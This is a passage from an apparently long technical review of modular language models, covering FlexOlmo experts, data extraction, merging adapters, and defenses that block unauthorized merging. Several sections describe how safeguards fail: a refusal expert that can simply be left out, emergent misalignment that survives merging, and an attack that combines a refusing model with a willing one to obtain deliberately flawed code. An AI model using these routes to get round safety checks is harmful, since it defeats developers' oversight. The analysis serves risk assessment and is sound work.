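2. Each owner builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention blocks, and trains the other on private text for 50 billion tokens. The new expert learns to work alongside the public one.
3. The owner also trains a router entry, the list of numbers that the router uses to score that expert. The entry starts as an average of embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the content of sample documents. The public expert's entry stays frozen, so that scores from different owners are comparable.
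4. Ai2 puts all the experts into one model and stacks their router entries.

During training, the router chooses only between each new expert and the public one, so it could send the new expert too many tokens once other owners' experts are present. To prevent this, the router picks expert *i* over the public expert only if *r*<sub>i</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>i</sub> is greater than *r*<sub>pub</sub>·*x*. Here *r*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>pub</sub> are the two experts' router entries, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is a negative number that makes the router less likely to pick expert *i*.

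An expert can be added to or removed from the finished model by adding or deleting its MLPs and router entry. This requires no more training, although Ai2 can improve the router by briefly training it further on public text that resembles the private sets.

The experts work much better together when their training is coordinated. In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks, but only 38.8 when the experts had trained without the frozen public expert. The public model alone scored 36.9. Modules from different owners can therefore work together, but these owners started from the same base and followed a procedure designed for combination. The owners were also simulated, as Shi and colleagues trained every expert themselves on seven stand-ins for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit posts.

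### What the modules add and what they cost to run

The table gives scores from the full test with eight experts, including the public one. The average covers 31 tasks.

| Model | Average | Math | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary model trained further on math | 41.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Averaging the predictions of separate models | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 |
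| FlexOlmo, no extra router training | 51.3 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 |
| FlexOlmo, with extra router training | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The combined model keeps most of the math specialist's skill without its losses elsewhere. The abstract gives an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the gain calculated from the published averages is 24% with eight experts and 30% with four. Keeping the data separate lowers performance somewhat. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 after router training, while a mixture of experts trained on all the text together scored 46.3 with the same computing budget and 51.5 with twice as much.

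FlexOlmo also takes a lot of compute to run. It uses four of its eight experts for each token, which activates 20 billion of its 37 billion weights, compared with 7 billion for the public model. Using more than four experts didn't improve results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Later results suggest that combining the modules is less reliable than the table implies. The model card for Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T* gives scores for the released version of the combined model, which lacks the educational-text expert. This version averages 52.0 with extra router training but 39.3 without it, which is worse than the public model alone. Ai2 doesn't explain there why 39.3 is so far below the paper's 51.3.

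*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested FlexOlmo on three sets of commonsense questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. FlexOlmo scored 77.5, while averaging the weights of the three fine-tuned models scored 80.5. The three skills were closely related, which probably helped averaging.

### The extraction test

Shi and colleagues tested how much training text someone could recover from the math expert. They chose it because it was trained on its text three times instead of once, and repetition encourages memorization. They also call the math dataset the smallest of the seven, and conclude that the result for math is probably an upper bound for the other experts. But their data table lists 20.3 billion tokens of math and 9.9 billion of Reddit posts. If the Reddit expert also trained for 50 billion tokens, as their general description implies, it went through its text about five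 times. Other experts may therefore leak more than the math expert.

The test assumes an attacker who can run the model and already has the opening of a document. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the math training text and had the model continue the opening of each one several times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of character edits between them.

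The attack extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the math expert, compared with 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the math text. It also extracted 0.1% from the public model, which had seen none of the math text, apparently because some openings allow only one natural continuation. In a test to check that the attack worked, it recovered 60% from a model deliberately overtrained with 100 passes over a small dataset.

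Ai2's public announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), gives the 0.7% and 60% figures but not the 1.6%. This matters because someone who receives the math module can run it without the other owners' experts, and those experts may dilute what it memorized. The 1.6% comes from an ordinary model, not the module itself, so it doesn't measure that case exactly, but it suggests that 0.7% could be too low. Shi and colleagues report no error bars in the conference version, but with 10,000 documents, the sampling error on the 0.7% is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to other kinds of text.

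At a rate of 0.7%, about 7,000 of every million confidential documents would be recoverable, and their owner couldn't tell from the rate which ones. The test also misses partial leaks. A continuation that gave a patient's name and diagnosis correctly but garbled the rest would count as a failed extraction. However, many attackers would not have the opening of a confidential document, and the test does not show how much they could recover without it.

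The extraction rate is weak evidence of whether someone can copy the capability. Adding the experts raised the math score from 8.2 to about 50, yet the test recovered fewer than 1% of the math documents, so the skill doesn't depend on reciting them. A test of word-for-word recall also can't predict how well distillation would work.

Other parts of a mixture of experts can also reveal something about the data. FlexOlmo's router entry for an owner starts as the average embedding of a sample of 1,000 private documents, which coarsely summarizes their subject matter, and then changes during training. Jiang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that the entry exposes the average embedding of the owner's private text. Their alternative blends public samples into the average, but its protection relies on the size of the private dataset staying secret. *Characterizing Recoverable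 Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that the pattern of experts a model uses can be a fingerprint of its training data, and that outsiders can detect it through ordinary queries.

### Differentially private training

For private or sensitive text, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Adding or removing one record can change the probability that training produces a model in any given set by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is the privacy budget, usually with a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, so a large budget gives a much weaker guarantee. The usual method caps each record's effect on every training update and then adds random noise.

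The noise also obscures patterns the model should learn, so stronger privacy usually lowers quality, especially with small datasets. Shi and colleagues leave the choice to each owner and report no results for experts trained this way, so it is unknown how much quality a FlexOlmo module would lose.

*RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training mixtures of experts privately, shows that the accuracy lost to private training depends partly on the technique. On four language tasks, it was 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than private training of a single LoRA adapter at ε = 8, and 0.7 to 4.5 points more accurate at ε = 1. These figures compare two private methods, so they don't measure the loss relative to ordinary training. On one of the tasks, attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data worked better as ε increased, and they generally worked better against RAPTOR than against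 the other private methods. Some of RAPTOR's extra accuracy therefore came with extra leakage, though within the same formal privacy limit.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each document is one record, a patient who appears in forty documents gets much weaker protection than one who appears once.

### Leaving an expert out after sharing it

Leaving an expert out of a single copy of the model removes its data very thoroughly. Unlike GRAM's core, the attention blocks and the public expert never train on the sensitive text. The extra router training adjusts the remaining router entries while the expert is present, but this leaves at most a faint trace. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, and its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

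As with GRAM, though, the public base model keeps whatever it learned from general text. It scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system. Withholding a module would remove more of the system's ability in math, where the public model had little ability of its own.

The promise in Ai2's announcement that owners can deactivate their data "at any time" holds only where the owner or a trusted host controls every copy of the module. Ai2's model card lists separately published models for math, news, code, academic papers, creative writing and Reddit. Anyone who downloaded one can keep using it even if the official model leaves that expert out.

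A Danish team has already modified and recombined the published experts without Ai2's involvement. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the six available experts with a compact LoRA adapter and combined the results. Their model had less than a third of the weights but averaged 47.2 on six groups of general tests, compared with 45.5 for the full-size experts. They had to leave out only the educational-text expert, which Ai2 hadn't published.

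Each full-size expert has 4.3 billion weights, while the smallest adapter, for news, has about 1.5 million. Pirchert and colleagues didn't test news writing or programming, so their results don't show how much of each specialty remained. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the Danish project eventually aims for a system whose users download only the experts they need.

Ai2's follow-up, BAR, extends the design to post-training, where a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) found that keeping the shared layers frozen no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with them frozen and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that handle input and output tokens. BAR therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers, then averages the resulting versions. Deleting an expert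 afterwards would probably leave some influence of its data in those averaged layers, so removal is less complete than in FlexOlmo.

One of BAR's experts is trained to refuse harmful requests, and adding it raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. Anyone running an open-weight release could leave that expert out as easily as any other, so safeguards placed in a removable module are optional for whoever runs the model.

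## Merging: which capabilities survive when separately trained weights are combined

FlexOlmo's experts worked well together because each owner trained around the same frozen public expert. Most adapters are not trained this way, and a user with permission for several modules may merge them in ways their developers never planned. If merging can produce a capability that none of the parts has, that user may be able to get a withheld module's capability by merging the modules they already have.

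In published experiments, some merged models have solved problems that none of their parent models could, while others performed far worse than a single model trained on all the data together. None of these experiments tested whether merging can rebuild a withheld module, so they are evidence on that question only by analogy.

### Why a common ancestor matters

The simplest merge sets each weight to the mean of its values in the two models. This makes sense for models fine-tuned from the same base, because their neurons mostly stay in the same order.

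Researchers check whether two models are compatible by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. If the loss stays low throughout, the models have linear mode connectivity. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) traces an early test of this to 2020, when researchers continued training copies of one partly trained network on the same data in different orders.

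Reordering one network's neurons to match another's sometimes makes unrelated models compatible. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) did this for large image-recognition networks in seconds to minutes, but narrow networks still merged poorly. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that very wide networks average well without reordering, though independently trained models are still generally hard to merge. These findings matter little for capability modules, which normally share a base model.

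The adapters' base models have to match closely, however. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four sound adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1, then added one made for the earlier Llama 3. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 70.7% for the unmerged model, 61.5% with the four adapters and 38.1% with the fifth added. The fifth adapter's public page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Comparing outputs on ten short prompts didn't reveal the problem.

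Aharon and colleagues then audited 80 public LoRA adapters, 40 from searches for a Llama 3.1 model and 40 from searches for version 0.3 of a Mistral model. They checked whether each adapter's configuration file named exactly the searched-for model as its base, and whether the adapter changed the weights more than trivially. Only six (7.5%) passed, all for Llama. Eighteen wouldn't load, 41 named a different base, and 11 barely changed the weights.

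The paper describes the 7.5% as the share of adapters that pass "for their declared base", which makes public adapters sound worse than they are. The base was the one Aharon and colleagues searched for, so an adapter made for Mistral version 0.2 failed the audit even if it works perfectly on version 0.2. The figure is a fair guide to what someone would find by searching for adapters and using them without checking. But anyone can check an adapter's base by reading one line of a file, so these mismatches mainly hinder careless users.

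### Merges that outperform their parts

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all three fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. They tested the merged model on 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, and accepted an answer only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 9.6%, the mathematics models scored 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. The merged model also solved some problems that all three original models got wrong.

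The result depended heavily on the proportions. Merging the same three parents with two standard recipes, at commonly recommended settings, produced models that scored 4.4% and 35.2%. Akiba and colleagues found their better mixture with an automated search that scored candidate merges on 1,069 other Japanese problems. This kind of search requires a way to measure the desired skill. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2% at best, so in this case merging used the examples more effectively than further training.

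*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain from merging two adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The test used word problems with difficult arithmetic, so a model did better if it could write a short program to do the calculation. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems. It solved 8.0% with a coding adapter, 14.2% with a mathematics adapter, and 21.1% with the two merged. A single adapter trained on both datasets solved 18.8%. The merging method requires a little training, because it learns the mixing proportions from a small sample of the original data.

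Prabhakar and colleagues calculate that the merged model solved some problems that neither adapter could solve alone, about 5% of the total. This assumes that each adapter still solved everything the base model solved. Without that assumption, the two adapters might have solved up to 22.2% of the problems between them, enough to cover all the merged model's successes. The Japanese result is stronger evidence on this point because Akiba and colleagues compared the models problem by problem.

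In both experiments, the parent models already had the skills the test required, and merging let one model use them together. Other work fits this pattern. *MERGE³* (2025) merged an English mathematics model with models tuned for other languages, and the merged models beat both parents by 10–20% on translated problems. *LatentSkill* (2026) merged two adapters for simulated household tasks and gained four successes in 31 attempts, but only with a method that matched up what the adapters had in common.

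A withheld module therefore looks easier to recreate by merging if it mostly combines two permitted skills than if it holds facts that neither permitted module contains. For example, if the permitted modules contain no information about a particular pathogen, these experiments give no reason to think that merging them would supply that information.

### A skill that only joint training produced

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies capabilities that appear during fine-tuning although nobody trained for them. In at least one of the paper's September 2026 experiments, all of which used LoRA adapters, merging failed to recreate such a capability.

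Activation oracles are models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One adapter was trained to classify this activity, another to answer questions about a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and a third to do both. Zhou and Rodolà tested all three on extracting a secret word that a target model had learned to conceal, a task none of the adapters had been trained on. The jointly trained adapter succeeded 23.7% of the time, and neither of the others exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task adapters scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the method and proportions.

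The limit arises because a weighted merge can only scale the two adapters' weight changes and add them together. Zhou and Rodolà calculated that the best such sum captured 37% of the joint adapter's weight change in one base model and 30% in another, measured by squared size. Letting the proportions vary across the network raised these figures by only three percentage points. The remainder scored 0% when used alone, but adding it back to the best sum gradually restored the full skill. Neither adapter contained this missing part, and it had not been lost through cancellation, since the two adapters' weight changes were almost perpendicular.

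| Experiment | Best part alone | Merged | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues: mathematics in Japanese | 30.0% | 4.4–52.0%, depending on the recipe | Not tested |
| Prabhakar and colleagues: mathematics with code | 14.2% | 21.1% | 18.8% |
| Zhou and Rodolà: extracting a secret word | 9.5% | 6.2–12.6%, depending on the recipe | 23.7% |

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging can't create a capability of this kind. Their results support a narrower claim, that merging did worse than joint training, because their best merge still slightly outperformed the better parent model. Prabhakar and colleagues instead found that merging outperformed joint training. Developers therefore can't count on merging to do worse than joint training, and they have no reliable way yet to predict which result they will get.

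### Shared and unshared capabilities

Zhou and Rodolà also merged adapters with emergent misalignment, a known effect in which fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one narrow field makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The merged models kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment predicted by averaging the two parents, at every proportion tested and on both base models. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with a harmless one in equal parts, about 1% of the broad misalignment remained.

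When only one parent adapter was misaligned, the broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow behavior the adapter was trained to produce. In a Qwen model with a 40% share of a harmless adapter, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two rates of decline in 28 combinations of model and proportion. Broad misalignment faded faster by a statistically clear margin in 22, and the narrow behavior did so in none. An auditor who tested the merged model only for broad misalignment could therefore approve it while it still gave dangerous medical advice.

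For most of these tests, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless adapter to the same size as the harmful one. Without that scaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm at a 10% share. The strength of the effect clearly depends on which adapter is merged with the harmful one.

Dilution from merging does little to protect a developer from someone who has obtained a withheld module, because that person can attach the module alone at full strength. Dilution matters more when someone merges many parts into one model and tests only the merged model.

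### Skills lost in a merge

Merging also weakens skills that developers deliberately trained. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Its developers had fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3-32B, on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples. It became good at proofs, but its accuracy at calling software tools fell from 89.4% to nearly zero.

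In April 2026, Chung and colleagues reported trying to restore tool calling in the prover by merging it with the original Qwen model, varying the proportions in steps of ten percentage points. As Qwen's share rose, the merged model called tools more often but proved fewer theorems, and no mixture was strong at both. This is roughly what one would expect, since merging a fine-tuned model with its base scales down the task vector and so weakens whatever fine-tuning added.

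The prover still had its tool-calling skill, though. When Chung and colleagues fine-tuned it on just 100 examples of tool use in Lean, its accuracy on a general tool-calling test rose to 83.8%. So a developer can't conclude that a capability they tried to remove is gone just because merging doesn't bring it back.

Merging a model with its base can also weaken its safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports this for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. As the base's share rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell toward the base's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base. That argument doesn't extend to merging in a capability module, which may hold knowledge that the public base lacks.

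Losses become more uneven when a merge has many parts. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 randomly chosen groups of eight adapters for Mistral 7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance.

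In a separate test, Cao and colleagues averaged eight fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell from 96.0% to 94.5%, while accuracy on a test of pronoun meaning fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. The choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of merging method. Merges tended to fail when the models represented their tasks very differently internally. Direct conflicts between the models' weight changes, which several merging methods are designed to resolve, barely predicted failure.

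In *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting*, Li, Han and colleagues (November 2026) merged image-classification models trained separately on up to 100 tasks. They measured accuracy on the 20% of tasks that each merge preserved worst. With 100 models merged, eleven methods kept only 12–39% of the original models' accuracy on those tasks. With 20 models, the same methods kept 68% on average. Giving more weight to badly preserved tasks raised the 100-task results by about six percentage points on average.

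Averages hide much of this damage. The strongest standard method in that test scored 73.4% across all 100 tasks, compared with 89.8% for the separate experts, but on its worst fifth of tasks it kept only 39% of the experts' accuracy. Language models may behave differently, although Cao and colleagues' results were similarly uneven with only eight tasks.

A user who merged many permitted modules would probably get a poor model, but could instead attach only the modules that a task requires. Roland and colleagues found only small losses with four GRAM modules active together. The large losses in big merges are therefore weak evidence that a small, well-chosen combination is safe.

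### Combinations of models judged safe

People can also combine models without merging any weights. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) assumed an attacker who could only send queries to two models, a capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that was more willing. Across 300 tasks, they measured how often the attacker obtained working code with a deliberate security flaw.

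An attacker using Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, compared with no more than about 3% using either model alone. Claude's part of the work was harmless in itself, so the attack succeeded without breaking its safeguards. A ban on merging weights would not have prevented the attack, because it did not involve merging them.

Some of these pairs fit the label "safe" less well than others. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of attempts alone and in 50% when paired with Claude 3 Opus. The models are also old, and GPT-4, itself a language model, judged whether the code worked. Even so, the jump from 3% to 43% is too large to dismiss as a grading error, and testing either model alone would not have revealed it.

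*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also build components that behave harmlessly alone but misbehave once merged, and that detectors failed to identify them before merging.

### Why approving modules one at a time is not enough

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no list of approved parts can classify every combination correctly. The paper is about AI agents, but the argument also applies to modules. Suppose A1 is dangerous only with B1, and A2 only with B2. A1 and B2 are safe together, as are A2 and B1, so all four should be on the approved list. But the list then includes both A1 and B1, which are dangerous together. A developer could prevent this by rejecting A1 and A2, but that would also block the two safe pairings.

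*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by modeling systems with rules, each of which unlocks a new capability when certain others are all present. If a forbidden capability requires two others, a person must have both to reach it. Spera says the mathematics is deliberately simple and notes that computer security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The combinations also appear to be common in practice, since Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks using several software tools involved a step that required more than one capability at once.

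Spera's method can quickly calculate everything a set of parts makes possible if someone has written down all the rules. Developers have no such rules for merged weights, so they have to test combinations. With *n* modules, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 sets of one or more. Twenty modules make 190 pairs and more than a million sets, and each additional module roughly doubles the number of sets.

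Testing each set of modules once may not be enough either. In the Japanese experiment, merges of the same three parent models scored from 4.4% to 52.0% depending on the recipe, so one failed recipe doesn't show that a combination is safe. Testing all the modules together doesn't show that smaller combinations are safe, because a large merge can weaken a capability that would be clear in a smaller one.

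The problem is much smaller for a hosted model, because the provider decides which modules can run together. A provider with five access tiers can test only the module sets that those tiers allow. It still has to consider users who move outputs from one module or model to another, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Once users hold the weights, the provider no longer controls the combinations. Users can then combine any modules they hold with compatible public adapters and anything that other users pass on.

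Auditing single modules is still worthwhile. Provenance checks catch adapters made for the wrong base model and adapters that do nothing. Aharon and colleagues stress that an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful, so developers also need to test what a module does. Such a test can find a module that is dangerous alone, but Zhou and Rodolà conclude that its results apply to a merged model only when the other parts share the behavior being tested.

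Auditors can use limited time better by starting with modules whose skills complement each other, since the successful merges followed that pattern. They should measure the specific harmful skill directly, because a broader warning sign may weaken before the skill does. Jones and colleagues also recommend repeating safety tests for as long as a model is in use, since each new release can be combined with everything already available. A successful merge in these tests shows that a combination is risky, but a failure rules out only the particular mixture tested.

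## Weights altered to prevent merging, and how the protection has fared

Several research groups have tried to prevent merging by altering a model before release so that it works normally alone but performs badly once someone merges it with another model. Their main aim is to protect intellectual property. They want to stop free-riders who download a model that someone else paid to fine-tune, ignore its license, and merge it with another model made from the same base. Developers can't test every combination of capability modules that users might merge, so the same protection could matter there too if it stopped users from merging permitted modules into something close to a withheld one.

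Five such defenses appeared between March 2025 and January 2026. In June 2026, another group largely undid three of them and partly undid a fourth, but did not test the fifth.

### Rearranging weights without changing the outputs

Merging relies on models derived from the same base keeping their neurons in the same order. A developer can change this order without changing the model's outputs by rearranging the neurons in an MLP block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Merging the altered model with another then mixes the weights of unrelated neurons.

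Attention blocks allow a different change, because they multiply some of their weights together and only the product affects the output. Suppose two such weights are 6 and 4, whose product is 24. Multiplying the first by ten and dividing the second by ten gives 60 and 0.4, and the product is still 24. Averaging these with the original 6 and 4 gives 33 and 2.2, which multiply to 72.6. Errors of this kind in every layer ruin the merged model.

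In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) combined both changes in a defense called PaRaMS. The protected model's outputs stay the same, so it loses no accuracy. In one test, they merged a model that reads house numbers with models for six other image tasks. The merged model's accuracy was 84.1% without protection and 7.1% with it.

PaRaMS protected LoRA adapters less well than fully fine-tuned models, because Wei and colleagues could apply only the rescaling to adapters. In a test of recognizing emotions in text, PaRaMS cut accuracy after merging from 97.6% to 21.4% for fully fine-tuned Llama 2 models, but only from 96.1% to 52.7% for adapters.

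Wei and colleagues also tested an opponent who knew how PaRaMS worked. In the house-number test, this opponent raised the merged model's accuracy from 7.1% to 80.3%. Setting a random tenth of the protected model's weights to zero limited the merged model's accuracy to 64.4%, but also lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeLock, which was designed to be harder to reverse. It leaves the MLP blocks unchanged and scrambles the attention weights with random matrices. The scrambling and its inverse are placed in weights that the model multiplies together, so they cancel and the outputs again stay the same. By a standard measure of distance, ordinary fine-tuning moved one group of attention weights 0.3 units from the starting model, PaRaMS moved them 20, and MergeLock moved them 270.

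The abstract of *Model Unmerging* reports that merged performance falls by over 95% in most cases. The main results are slightly weaker, with average losses between 89% and 96% depending on the protected task. Wang and colleagues then tried to realign the protected weights before merging. For a model that classifies scenes, this raised average merged accuracy from 3.8% to only 5.4%, while a similar attempt against PaRaMS raised it from 5.9% to 77.8%. They tried only one realignment method on MergeLock, so others might still work. MergeLock also lets a developer give approved users a secret key that restores the original weights. Tiered language models take this use of rearrangement further.

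Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, designed MergeBarrier for language models and tested it on models with 13 billion parameters. MergeBarrier transforms the attention weights and replaces part of each MLP block with a polynomial that gives nearly the same results, so the original MLP weights no longer appear in the released file. When the team merged a mathematics model with an instruction-following model, the merged model's accuracy on grade-school math problems was 62.2% without protection and zero with it.

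MergeBarrier can slightly reduce a model's accuracy because the polynomial is an approximation. The mathematics model's own accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.9%, while a programming model's stayed at 27.8%. The polynomial also takes more computation, although Li and colleagues argue that running its terms in parallel avoids most of the delay.

Li and colleagues argue that recovering the original MLP weights is infeasible because it would require solving Learning With Errors, a cryptography problem they describe as NP-hard. Cryptographers have good reasons to think the problem is hard, but nobody has proved that it is NP-hard.

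### Building the protection in during training

MergeGuard and TRAP² change what the model learns instead of rearranging its finished weights. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeGuard, which first trains the model further with a penalty on large weights, spreading the information about a task across many small ones. It then subtracts part of the task vector from selected weights, sparing the layers that matter most to the model's own performance. The protected model tolerates this damage on its own, but not the further disruption from merging.

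Across eight image tasks, MergeGuard reduced average accuracy after merging from 84.5% to 40.3%. The starting model scored 65.1% before any fine-tuning, so a free-rider would have done better to leave the protected model out.

MergeGuard's published scores show that the protected model loses an average of 1.8 percentage points in performance, and 4.4 points on satellite images, although the abstract gives a loss of less than 1.5%. Chen and colleagues also exclude LoRA adapters from the attacks they consider, which is a serious gap for a developer distributing capability modules, since these are often adapters.

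In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (January 2026), Jang, Kim and colleagues address this gap with TRAP². They first tried the older defenses on adapters for an image model. The unprotected adapters averaged 88.1% when used alone. MergeLock reduced this to about 6% at best, because an adapter has to fit a base model that its users already have, and scrambling only the adapter breaks the fit. PaRaMS left the adapters usable but had almost no effect on merging.

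Merging usually changes the strength at which each adapter acts. Averaging four adapters, for example, applies each at a quarter of its normal strength. TRAP² exploits this by fine-tuning an adapter to perform well at full strength and poorly at other strengths. The protected adapters still averaged 88.1% when used alone.

Jang and colleagues then merged one protected adapter with seven unprotected ones in thirteen ways. Average accuracy on the protected task was between 23% and 42%, compared with 48–55% when no adapter had protection. Every merge with a protected adapter did worse than the starting model, which scored 42.5%. But even the unprotected merges were far below the 88.1% that the adapters reached alone, so a free-rider had fairly little to gain from merging eight of them even without protection.

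TRAP² also works for complete models. With full fine-tuning, it lowered merged accuracy from 50–62% to 28–42%, while standalone accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.4%. In a smaller test with mathematics adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the protected adapters worked alone but failed when merged in pairs.

The protection makes each training step take 1.72 times as long, and the developer has to tune one setting for each dataset. Jang and colleagues tested attackers who had some examples of the protected task. Fine-tuning the merged model on those examples brought its accuracy to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% when no adapter was protected. A distillation method that learned better merging proportions reached 49.2%, compared with 73.8% without protection.

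TRAP² would also hinder legitimate uses. A customer permitted to use two modules couldn't merge them, and Jang and colleagues treat authorized merging as out of scope. A provider probably also couldn't run a protected module at partial strength, which Roland and colleagues did with GRAM.

### The June 2026 test

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, tested whether an outsider could undo the protection. Their attacker has the weights of the public starting model, the protected model, and other models fine-tuned from the same starting model, but doesn't know which model is protected or which defense its developer used.

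The researchers tested MergeLock, MergeBarrier and two versions of PaRaMS, one of which also sets some weights to zero. In the image test, they protected one of eight models at a time, merged all eight, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model, they averaged scores for mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| Protection | Images, merged | Images, protection undone | Language, merged | Language, protection undone |
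|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – | 49.1% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% | 3.1% | 48.9% |
| PaRaMS with some weights set to zero | 5.5% | 65.0% | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% | 2.3% | 49.0% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% | 15.8% | 47.1% |

An attacker can use the public starting model as a reference for undoing any of the four defenses, because fine-tuning changes a model so little.

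The starting model is also the right baseline for the image scores, since a free-rider could use it without merging anything. Jang and colleagues tested the same type of image model on seven of the eight tasks and found that it averaged about 46% before fine-tuning. Ordinary merging averaged 68% on those seven tasks, 22 percentage points more. Undoing PaRaMS or MergeLock recovered about 21 of those points, and undoing MergeBarrier recovered about 15. MergeBarrier therefore still blocked nearly a third of the free-rider's gain in the image test, but very little of it in the language test.

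These results overturn the earlier evidence that MergeLock resists realignment. They also limit the value of the cryptographic argument for MergeBarrier, which concerns exact recovery of the original MLP weights, because a useful merge doesn't require exact recovery. Combining PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier didn't help either. Guo and colleagues brought that combination from 4.2% back to 60.7%, almost the same as for MergeBarrier alone.

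In a separate comparison on the same image tasks, they raised merged accuracy under MergeGuard's protection from 34.0% to 50.6%. Recovery was almost complete for satellite images, at 68.5% accuracy compared with 69.3% for an ordinary merge, but accuracy on handwritten digits reached only 49.0%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary merge.

The two groups disagree about which defense is stronger before anyone tries to undo it. Chen and colleagues found that merged models averaged 63.4% accuracy with PaRaMS and 40.3% with MergeGuard. Guo and colleagues used the same type of image model and the same eight tasks, and got 6.1% with PaRaMS and 43.4% with MergeGuard. Wei and colleagues originally reported 6–7% for PaRaMS in a similar test, so the 63.4% probably reflects a problem with how Chen and colleagues applied it.

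Guo and colleagues neither tested nor mentioned TRAP². Their result may not apply to it, because TRAP² doesn't disguise an ordinary set of weights by rearranging them. The only evidence for TRAP²'s strength comes from its designers, which was also true of MergeLock before the June test.

### The proposed repair

Guo and colleagues also propose Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning, a defense against their own attack. During fine-tuning, the developer pushes the attention weights a set distance from their starting values, then scrambles them much as MergeLock does. The added distance makes the starting model a less useful reference point for the attack.

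In the image test, merged accuracy was 4.6% with the repair and 27.4% after the attack, well below the starting model's own score. Average standalone accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Results were similar for a larger image model, where merged accuracy was 4.5% before the attack and 29.3% after, compared with 84.6% for an ordinary merge.

This is promising, but it shows only that the repair resists an attack that predates it. An attacker who knew about the repair might try a different attack, as happened with the earlier defenses. Nobody else appears to have published a test of the repair.

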